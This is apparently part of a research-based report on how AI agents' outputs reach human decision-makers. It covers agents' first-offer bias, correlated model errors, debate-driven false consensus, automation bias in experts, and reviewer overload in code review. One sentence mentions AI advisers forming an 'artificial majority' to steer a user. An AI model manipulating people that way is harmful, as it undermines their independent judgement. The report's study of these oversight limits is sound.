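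The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, with the first proposal winning 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Even there, a contractor whose reply moved from third to first could expect 4.5 times as many jobs without changing the price or the work. This is probably because paying for an acceptable proposal completes the agent's task, while waiting for a better one doesn't visibly advance it. Sellers in such a market would do well to spend money on faster replies before better products. A supplier whose staff check the stock before answering would lose to one whose agent answers immediately.

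Bansal and colleagues report how often each proposal won but not how much better the rejected ones were, so the claim that speed beats quality is an inference. If three offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first one. The researchers' other results suggest that customers can lose out when agents have to search through many businesses. When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the value to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

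Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents into conversations with businesses that don't fit, so the first proposals are often poor. If so, accepting the first offer does little harm when someone has already screened the suppliers, but a lot in a wide search, which is one of the main things companies want agents for. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents in a real market.

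Agents can also lean toward a value that is already filled in. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, found that models' choices shifted toward pre-filled numbers. The effect ranged from strong to almost none, depending on the wording around the number.

### Why three approvals may count as one

Having agents judge separately prevents copying, but it makes their agreement more reliable than a single verdict only if their mistakes differ. Suppose three agents check the packaging supplier without seeing one another's verdicts, each is right 70% of the time, and all three approve. If their mistakes are independent, the approval is right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third verdicts add no information, and the approval is right 70%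 of the time.

Agents built on the same model are likely to be nearer the 70%. They learned from the same data and have the same gaps, so if one misreads a penalty clause, the others may well misread it too. Running a model several times helps against random errors, which differ from run to run, but not against a misconception that every copy shares.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one large set of results, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped. A second opinion from another leading model may therefore be worth less than that model's accuracy suggests.

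*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and would have cost less than asking all 15.

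*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement also depends on how many answers there are to choose from and how tempting a particular wrong one is, so these percentages don't measure how alike the models are. Two lawyers with nothing in common might fall for the same trick question. It makes little difference to the manager whether the agents agree on a wrong answer because they share a background or because the question misled them. But the question can mislead a different company's model too, so switching to one may remove only part of the problem.

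Models' confidence doesn't reliably warn that a shared answer is wrong either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models tested got six of 46 difficult questions wrong. The sample is small, and the overlap between GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models could have been due to chance.

All of these comparisons are between different models, so they are only indirect evidence about copies of one model. The closest case is a pair of related Llama models in *Correlated Errors*, one built from the other's language model, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Copies given different personas are evidently less independent than different people. In the song experiment, even in the independent worlds, agents with different personas concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs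 than people did. On a scale where 0 means equal shares for every song and values near 1 mean that one song takes nearly everything, the agents averaged 0.45 and the people 0.19.

### When arguing helps

A vote counts answers, not the reasons for them. In a debate, agents exchange arguments and can revise their answers, so one agent that is right may convince the rest. The potential gain is large. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one.

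Experiments on debate between agents have had mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Hashemi and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that debate improved factual accuracy, and Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), who found that it lowered accuracy when agents gave up correct answers. They also cite Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more than peers who agreed on a right one helped them.

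This makes it hard to fix debate by telling agents to be more stubborn. According to the same review, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 23 models and found that measures that helped a model resist wrong peers generally made it less open to right ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved both resistance and openness on questions whose answers a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and factual questions. In a task with seven agents and some misinformation, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents with more links to one another agreed sooner but were at greater risk of confidently agreeing on something false.

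So debate seems most likely to improve accuracy when at least one agent starts out right and the others can check its argument. The cascade model suggests that each agent should also commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Agents can usefully argue about whether a quote of 21 cents a box with free delivery beats one of 19 cents plus freight, because any of them can redo the sum. But they can't check whether a supplier will deliver by Friday, so a debate about that may bring them to agree, and make the page the manager reads sound more certain, without giving them better grounds for their answer.

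### A shortlist without arrival times

Suppose 11 suppliers answered the manufacturer's agent, and the purchasing manager gets a shortlist of three with a note that all the reviewing agents support it. The shortlist gives prices, delivery dates and reasons, but not the order in which the offers came in or in which the agents gave their verdicts.

She could make a simple check, but only with the arrival times. There are 165 ways to pick three suppliers out of 11, so if speed had nothing to do with merit, the three best offers would also be the three earliest only once in 165 times. If the shortlist were the first three replies, she would have good reason to ask what the other eight had offered. A shortlist of the second, seventh and tenth would suggest that the agent had waited and compared. The check isn't proof, since a supplier with boxes in stock may both answer and deliver sooner.

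The order of the verdicts matters for the same reason. If each reviewing agent recorded its choice before seeing the others', the manager has several opinions, though fewer than it seems if they all come from one model. If the agents answered in turn and could see earlier choices, she may in effect have only the first one or two opinions, with the rest following them. The page looks the same in both cases, so she can't tell how much weight to give the agreement, or whether one more fact from her would have changed it.

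## How far do people defer to what the agents hand them?

The purchasing manager can still reject a shortlist that every agent supports. If the agents slanted the framing or agreed too hastily, whether this results in an order depends on how closely she checks the shortlist and how much it sways her.

### Wrong advice, missing warnings and first numbers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate independent checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (errors of omission). The manager makes the first kind of error if she signs with a supplier whose penalty clause the agent misread, and the second if she never asks about a fourth supplier because the shortlist stops at three.

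Recent experiments mostly test for errors of commission, which are easy to measure by planting a wrong suggestion and counting who follows it. They provide much less evidence about errors of omission, although a summary or shortlist is more likely to cause those.

Anchoring is the pull that a first figure or verdict exerts on a later judgment. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

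weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. If the manager would have guessed 20 cents a box, the page recommends 25, and she gives the page a weight of 0.44, she ends up at 22.2 cents. On an order of 40,000 boxes, that 2.2-cent difference comes to $880.

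Moving toward advice is often sensible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it would usually be rational to move about halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice, but people on average moved only about 30% of the way. Anchoring does harm when people can't discount bad advice enough.

### Twenty-eight pathology experts and a countdown

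Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were very accurate for about half the images and often far off for the rest. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

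Laboratories need about 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted how often an expert's estimate moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted assessments. Earlier medical studies found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

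The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among the cases where an expert could have been misled. But people who estimate cell counts by eye often give a different answer the second time, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 corrections might have happened anyway.

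There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could be chance. The anchoring result is firmer because it uses all 560 assessments. The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 overall, 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Poor AI predictions influenced them less, but still had some effect.

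Even so, the AI helped on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A hospital that looked only at these averages would approve of the system and might miss the reversals.

### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Radiologists in an older experiment did far worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

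Part of the contrast with the pathologists comes from how the rates were calculated. Only 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so even if wrong advice caused every lost rating, it spoiled about 18% of all the inexperienced readers' ratings and 11% of the very experienced readers'. Both rates are still higher than the pathologists' 7%, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

The closest test of language-model advice is a randomised trial of physicians with training in AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, in which doctors diagnose cases with help from ChatGPT-4o. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares doctors who received some erroneous recommendations with others who received only error-free ones. All the doctors could choose whether to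 consult the advice. According to AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

The newsletter attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The trial measures the effect of bad advice compared with good advice. Some of the 14-point loss may come from doctors who followed a wrong recommendation, and some from doctors who ignored it but lacked the help that the comparison group had. The mammogram figures have the same weakness, since the higher percentages come from cases with correct suggestions. Neither comparison shows how the doctors would have done without AI, which a hospital or purchasing department would want to know before buying an AI system.

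### When disagreeing takes more work

Accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it means finding something better. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this difference in effort with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, and the other half also had to enter the right one.

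Those who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But the extra work also made people less likely to "correct" figures that were right. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and there was no difference after adjustment for the workers' characteristics. Whether this greater reluctance to object is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. For the manager, a needless question to a supplier takes a few minutes, but a missed penalty clause could do much more harm.

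Every worker in the trial saw suggestions labelled as AI, so the trial can't separate trust in a machine from a wish to avoid typing. But workers with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall, which suggests that trust played a part. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, so three may be too few to affect it.

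Workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for what counts as an emission to spot. If purchasing is similar, a manager will usually notice a price of $21 a box that should be 21 cents. She is much less likely to notice that the agent compared one quote that includes freight with another that doesn't.

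### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that AI has changed how people reason as well as what they rely on. Psychologists often distinguish quick intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt AI output with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation.

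They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), nearly 10,000 trials. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the assistant gave faulty advice. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. An 80% acceptance rate would leave at most 20% correct, so the two figures probably count different trials, perhaps because some participants never consulted the assistant. Many people fail such puzzles without help, so the advice can't have caused all of the wrong answers.

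Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 people in one experiment only 30 seconds for each puzzle, and offered financial incentives in another. These conditions changed how well people did, but faulty AI advice reduced accuracy in all of them. People who trusted AI more followed the faulty advice more often, while those who enjoy hard thinking or are good at unfamiliar problems followed it less.

The results support the claim that people often accept an AI's answer without working through the problem. They don't establish that a third system of thought exists, since someone who trusts an assistant and skips the effort would behave the same way. The puzzles are also short and matter little to the participants, who may be more careful with their employer's money.

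People may not realize that they have deferred. According to PsyPost, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its advice was wrong. The pathologists also became more confident with AI, and the more confident they were in an assisted estimate, the more heavily they had relied on the system. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. AI improved the diagnoses of 65 and worsened those of 26, and both groups rated it as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was good. A company will therefore learn little about how well its buyers checked the agents' recommendations by asking whether they feel sure about them.

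### People who ignore good advice

Deference to AI is far from universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Among the studies in which domain experts worked on realistic tasks, three found much weaker automation bias than other studies usually find, and four found none. Laboratory tests with online workers may therefore overstate how much professionals defer to AI.

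Seven studies are not many, and the pathologists and radiologists were professionals too. Ziadeh and Knoche also observe that experts can often decide by looking at the raw data, such as a patient's record. That access may be much of what protects them, and a manager who gets a one-page summary doesn't have it. The survey also describes customisation bias, in which people who have adjusted a system trust it too much because they mistake its output for their own input. A manager who told the agent to weigh delivery above price could easily see its recommendation as her own preference and check it less.

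People also fail to use help that would have improved their decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access missed most of that possible gain, perhaps because they rejected the model's conclusions or never asked for them.

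*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured rejection more directly. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's advice with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. When their prediction was wrong and a single adviser was right, they switched 59% of the time on a stranger's income, 42% on whether someone would want a second date, and 36% on whether a defendant would reoffend. They also resisted wrong advice most often on reoffending, keeping a correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 49% for income. So people who resist wrong advice may also be less open to right advice, much as the debating models were with their peers.

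These experiments don't give a single rate of deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Randomised experiments have found the bias in several kinds of work, so its existence is well supported, but how often it would affect a purchase is much less certain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that even in medicine, most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from advice given while the work is under way.

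### When three advisers agree

People may give more weight to a page that reports the support of several agents than to one agent's verdict. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people make 50 predictions each, with one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Without advice, people were right about 64% of the time.

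Three advisers led to better decisions than one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), with no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three. How much people deferred depended mainly on whether the advisers agreed. With three advisers, the results were:

| Task | Switched to the advisers' majority, all three agree | Switched, one dissents | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, all three agree | Kept, one dissents |
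|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People's confidence rose when the advisers were unanimous and fell when one of them dissented. In groups of five, a single dissenter reduced how often people switched their answers from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, but made no reliable difference on the income task. When the advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

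Much of the response to unanimity was reasonable, though Tsuchiya and Baba call it overreliance. The models agreed when a case was clear enough for all of them to reach the same answer, not by random assignment, and unanimous advisers were right more often than divided ones. People who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up at least as accurate as those who disagreed with a divided one. But when all three advisers were wrong, most people who had initially been right gave up their answer.

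Unanimous advice from a company's agents could be much less useful than it was in this experiment, where the advisers never exchanged a message and the researchers had picked models whose predictions differed from case to case. Agents that debate first mostly end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 94% and 99% of groups that began with a disagreement were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when agents only reflected on their answers. When two of three agents started with the same view, the third often adopted it, even when it was wrong. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, and that a verification step that could correct decisions when used before the debate had no effect when used after it.

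If people trust agents that agree after a debate as much as agents that agree without one, they will trust the debaters too much. No experiment seems to have compared the two, but products that use such debates already exist. The Next Web describes one called Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate and vote on a user's life choices. A vote after a debate would hide the lone dissent that made people more careful in an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, who also warn that because AI advisers are easy to copy, someone could create an "artificial majority" to steer a user.

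The number of agents can matter even when they add no arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents that all took the same side. The content of the discussion was the same however many agents presented it. People moved further toward the agents' view with several agents than with one, and reported more pressure to agree. Again, five had no more effect than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved the other way. The issues had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pressure would lead people into mistakes. In a further test by Tsuchiya and Baba, giving agents faces, names and a conversational tone didn't increase reliance, which suggests that agents don't need to seem human for a group of them to exert pressure.

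### Has anyone measured the whole path?

No study appears to have traced an influence from an exchange between agents through to a human decision. The experiments on chains and herds end with the last agent, and the experiments on deference use advice that researchers prepared.

A few experiments come closer to the manager's situation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) puts a participant in a conversation alongside a second AI agent that is also a target of persuasion. It cites an earlier study in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's attitudes more than direct persuasion did. But people in these studies watch or join the conversation, while the manager sees only its result. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents exchanged messages in pairs for 40 rounds, and people's wording moved toward the agents'.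 People were less willing to adopt something from a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance was weaker in groups with many agents. They too took part in the exchange, and they could keep up with it.

Multiplying the effects from the separate studies gives only a rough estimate of how far a human reader would be swayed. In the Taiwanese recall experiment, the comments still shifted the third agent's verdict by 0.078 on the researchers' scale. If a reader gave that verdict the same weight as the pathologists gave their AI (0.44), her own view would shift by 0.078 × 0.44, or 0.034, about a tenth of a step on the original seven-point scale. A shift that small would change her decision only if she was almost undecided.

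The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The pathologists could examine the image themselves and had already made an estimate two weeks earlier, whereas a manager may see the agents' conclusion before she has formed any view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more with an AI's decision when they saw it first. The recall agents also had the official evidence, which a real handoff may leave out. On the other hand, a professional who distrusts the agents may give them hardly any weight.

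A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether framings pass through agents into human decisions. Researchers could run a chain of agents with and without a biased source, give the final page from each run to different buyers, and compare what they choose. Half the buyers could also get the original offers, which would show whether access to the evidence protects them. Until someone does this, the claim that framings reach human decisions this way remains a plausible inference from parts that have been tested separately.

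### Does supervising wear away the skill it needs?

All these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. A company that uses agents for years may face a problem that develops more slowly, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is happening at any moment. Yet they are still responsible for stepping in when the system fails, which is likely to be when the work is hardest.

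Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. A buyer who no longer compares bids has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and notice when something seems off. Because she joins only at the end, she also loses touch with the particular case. When requests are nearly always fine, she comes to think checking is unnecessary, and repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue. She may then start to judge by signs that are quick to read, such as fluent writing or the presence of citations. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experienced software developers already do something similar when they treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

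Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If that feedback includes careless approvals, later models may learn from them. The reviewers' decline would then affect the agents as well as the decisions, a step that Bainbridge's argument didn't include.

The paper argues a position and reports no new data. Its evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other work, some of it preliminary, such as a finding that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity. Connectivity during one kind of task is very different from a buyer's ability to spot a bad contract. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to follow similar reviewers for years, some with agents and some without, and regularly test how well they work alone.

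The experiments on deference partly support the idea that people become easier to mislead as they lose skill. Very experienced radiologists kept far more of their accuracy than less experienced ones when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI. However, these studies compared people with different amounts of experience at one point in time. They didn't find that anyone's skill had declined, and people who stay in a job for 15 years may differ in other ways from those who have just started.

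How much practice a company loses also depends on which work it hands over. Buyers lose little practice if the agents mostly seek bids that the buyers had no time to seek, as Keelvar reports of its added volume. A buyer who still negotiates the largest contracts herself might keep her skills for a long time. But small, routine orders are a good way for junior buyers to learn how suppliers bargain. If agents handle all of them, a company will need another way to train the people who will later check the agents.

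## How much can people review, and what happens when the output exceeds it?

Even a buyer who has kept all her skills can check only so much in a day. Review capacity is the number of items a group can check properly in a given time. When agents produce more than that, reviewers can let work pile up, check less of it, or check it less closely. Software companies faced this problem before purchasing departments did, so most of the evidence comes from code review.

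### Reading speed and checking speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and they can't go much faster without losing the meaning. According to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in a laboratory is no more than 800 words a minute, when words appeared one after another at the same point so that readers didn't have to move their eyes.

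Checking difficult text is slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes two old tests in which students had to find a word that didn't fit in each short passage. In one test, first-year students read about 212 words a minute. In the other, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Students doing the same kind of task with easy texts reached about 309. So people seem to slow down when the text is hard or the fault is well hidden, and both are likely in a supplier's terms.

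At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, the purchasing manager could read 2,380 words before her ten-minute offer expires, or about eight words from each of the agents' 300 messages.

Language models write much faster than people read, at speeds that vary with the model and the service. If an agent wrote 50 words a second, an assumed round figure, an average reader would need more than 12 hours to read what it wrote in one hour. Agents pause to wait for tools and for one another, but a company can run many of them at once.

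Code takes longer to check than prose. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) and found that review speed affected how many defects developers removed, even after accounting for their ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, so even careful reviewers can miss many.

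AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* similarly calls 200 lines a good limit for one review and 400 the absolute maximum, and recommends staying under 500 lines an hour. A blog post at mikeconley.ca, which seems to describe the same study, reports that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. That may be partly because people speed through simple code that has few faults. Kemerer and Paulk's result is more reliable because they adjusted for several such differences.

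At ten words per line, the agent in the example would write 200 lines in 40 seconds. A careful reviewer needs an hour to check them, which is 90 times as long.

### A thousand actions an hour

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each takes 20 actions an hour, and a proper check of one action takes three minutes. The company can work out how many people it needs to check everything:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × minutes per check / 60

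This gives 50 × 20 × 3 / 60 = 50 people, one for each agent, without allowing for breaks or other duties. A single reviewer can check 20 of the 1,000 actions, or 2%. If she catches half the faults in the actions she checks, she finds about 1% of all faults. To check all 1,000 actions, she would have 3.6 seconds for each, enough to read 14 words.

In three minutes, a reviewer can read about 700 words, with no time left to look anything up or think about them. If each check takes that long, an agent that takes 20 actions an hour keeps one person fully occupied. A company that wants a person to check every action saves labour only where checking an action is quicker than doing it.

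The number of reviewers needed also depends on what they have to check. Keelvar, whose purchasing platform was mentioned earlier, reports more than 15,000 agent-run events a month. Spending half an hour on each result would take 7,500 hours a month, or about 47 full-time people across all of Keelvar's customers, which is affordable. If every event produced 300 messages, as in the packaging example, spending three minutes on each message would take about 1,400 people. A company may be able to review every recommendation properly but be unable to review the exchanges that produced them.

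### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

A company with just enough reviewers for its average volume of requests would still fall behind at times, because requests don't arrive evenly. Several may come within a minute, and reviewers can't use an earlier quiet period to check them in advance.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer. Requests arrive at random, she takes them in order, and her checks vary randomly in length around an average. The average time from a request's arrival to the end of its check is then:

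average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both numbers per hour, and the answer is in hours. For a reviewer who can do 20 checks an hour, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
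| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 39 |

Going from 18 requests to 19.5 adds about 8% to the work but quadruples the time. At 20 requests, the queue keeps getting longer.

Changing the model's assumptions would change the exact times but not the steep rise. If every check took exactly three minutes, the average time would still go from about 17 minutes at 18 requests an hour to about 60 minutes at 19.5. If agents send their requests in bursts, waits are longer than in the table. A team that shares one queue can work closer to its limit, because whoever is free takes the next request.

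Deadlines reduce the usable capacity further. To keep the average turnaround at ten minutes, the reviewer in the table can accept no more than 14 requests an hour, and in this model 37% of them would still take longer than ten minutes. She would also be idle 30% of the time. If the company sends her more requests to fill that time, more offers will expire.

The same formula shows why a busy reviewer is tempted to check less carefully. Suppose she receives 19.5 requests an hour and cuts her average check from three minutes to two. Her capacity rises from 20 requests an hour to 30, and the average time from a request's arrival to her decision drops from two hours to under six minutes. Anyone who monitors only these times will think the problem has been solved, because they don't show that the checks have become less careful.

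### A company that tripled its code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

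The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. By then, it had labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many.

The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, that would raise the time to review it from about 10 minutes to 18. With twice as many changes per reviewer, carefully reviewing everything would have taken each person about three and a half times as long as before.

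The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all changes.

People reviewed many more changes even as the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes at the start, the company later had 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the later 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

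A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to fix. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent reading. But it would be surprising if developers had improved so much that the share of their changes needing comments halved, just as the changes got longer and reviewers got busier.

Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing faster. So the company had both problems the queue formula predicts, longer waits and pressure to spend less time on each check.

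### What flat revert rates can and can't show

The share of reverts, which undo changes that have already gone in, stayed flat and even fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let many more obvious faults through. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

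It is reasonable evidence for that, and it should count against any claim that quality collapses as soon as people stop reading every line. The automated reviewer may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch, or the reviews people dropped may never have caught much.

Slower or less visible damage is harder to rule out, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were looking. Counting reverts also misses faults that users tolerate and code that works now but will be hard to change later. The company's label for AI-written changes may have been applied more often to safe changes, which would make AI-written changes look better than they should in comparison with the rest.

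The number of faults can also grow while their rate stays flat. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in changes overall. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. He and colleagues had no records showing which faults the fixes addressed, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old problems or new ones.

Besides catching faults, review keeps developers familiar with code that others wrote. If they lose that familiarity, the company may not notice until something breaks.

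The study looked at one company that bought its developers as much AI as they wanted, so others may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers. It covers the link between large volumes of machine output and the people who check it, but doesn't test whether a framing passed from agent to agent. Mistakes in purchasing are also harder to fix, because a company can't undo a signed contract by itself the way programmers can revert a change.

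### What reviewers report

He and colleagues used records of what developers did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on developers' own accounts, from 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large multinational software company.

In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said easier. Forty-seven percent said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. More people also felt pressure to review faster. One interviewee said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

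Developers reported that the person who submitted a change now more often couldn't explain or justify it. A reviewer who used to ask a colleague why the code worked in a certain way now has to work out the reason herself, and a count of changes per reviewer doesn't include that time. The purchasing manager would have the same trouble if she asked her staff why an agent had rejected a supplier.

Most respondents said their reviews had shifted toward design and purpose, and some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now dealt with the small mistakes. Most also said that AI had made their own reviewing better and faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because those with the most to review are the most likely to look for help.

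Only about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues contacted answered, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to reply. People also may not remember how thorough they were a year or two ago. Still, the respondents' accounts fit the records from the other company, where reviewers had about twice as many changes to deal with but the median reviewer commented on no more changes than before.

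### The gap that disappears

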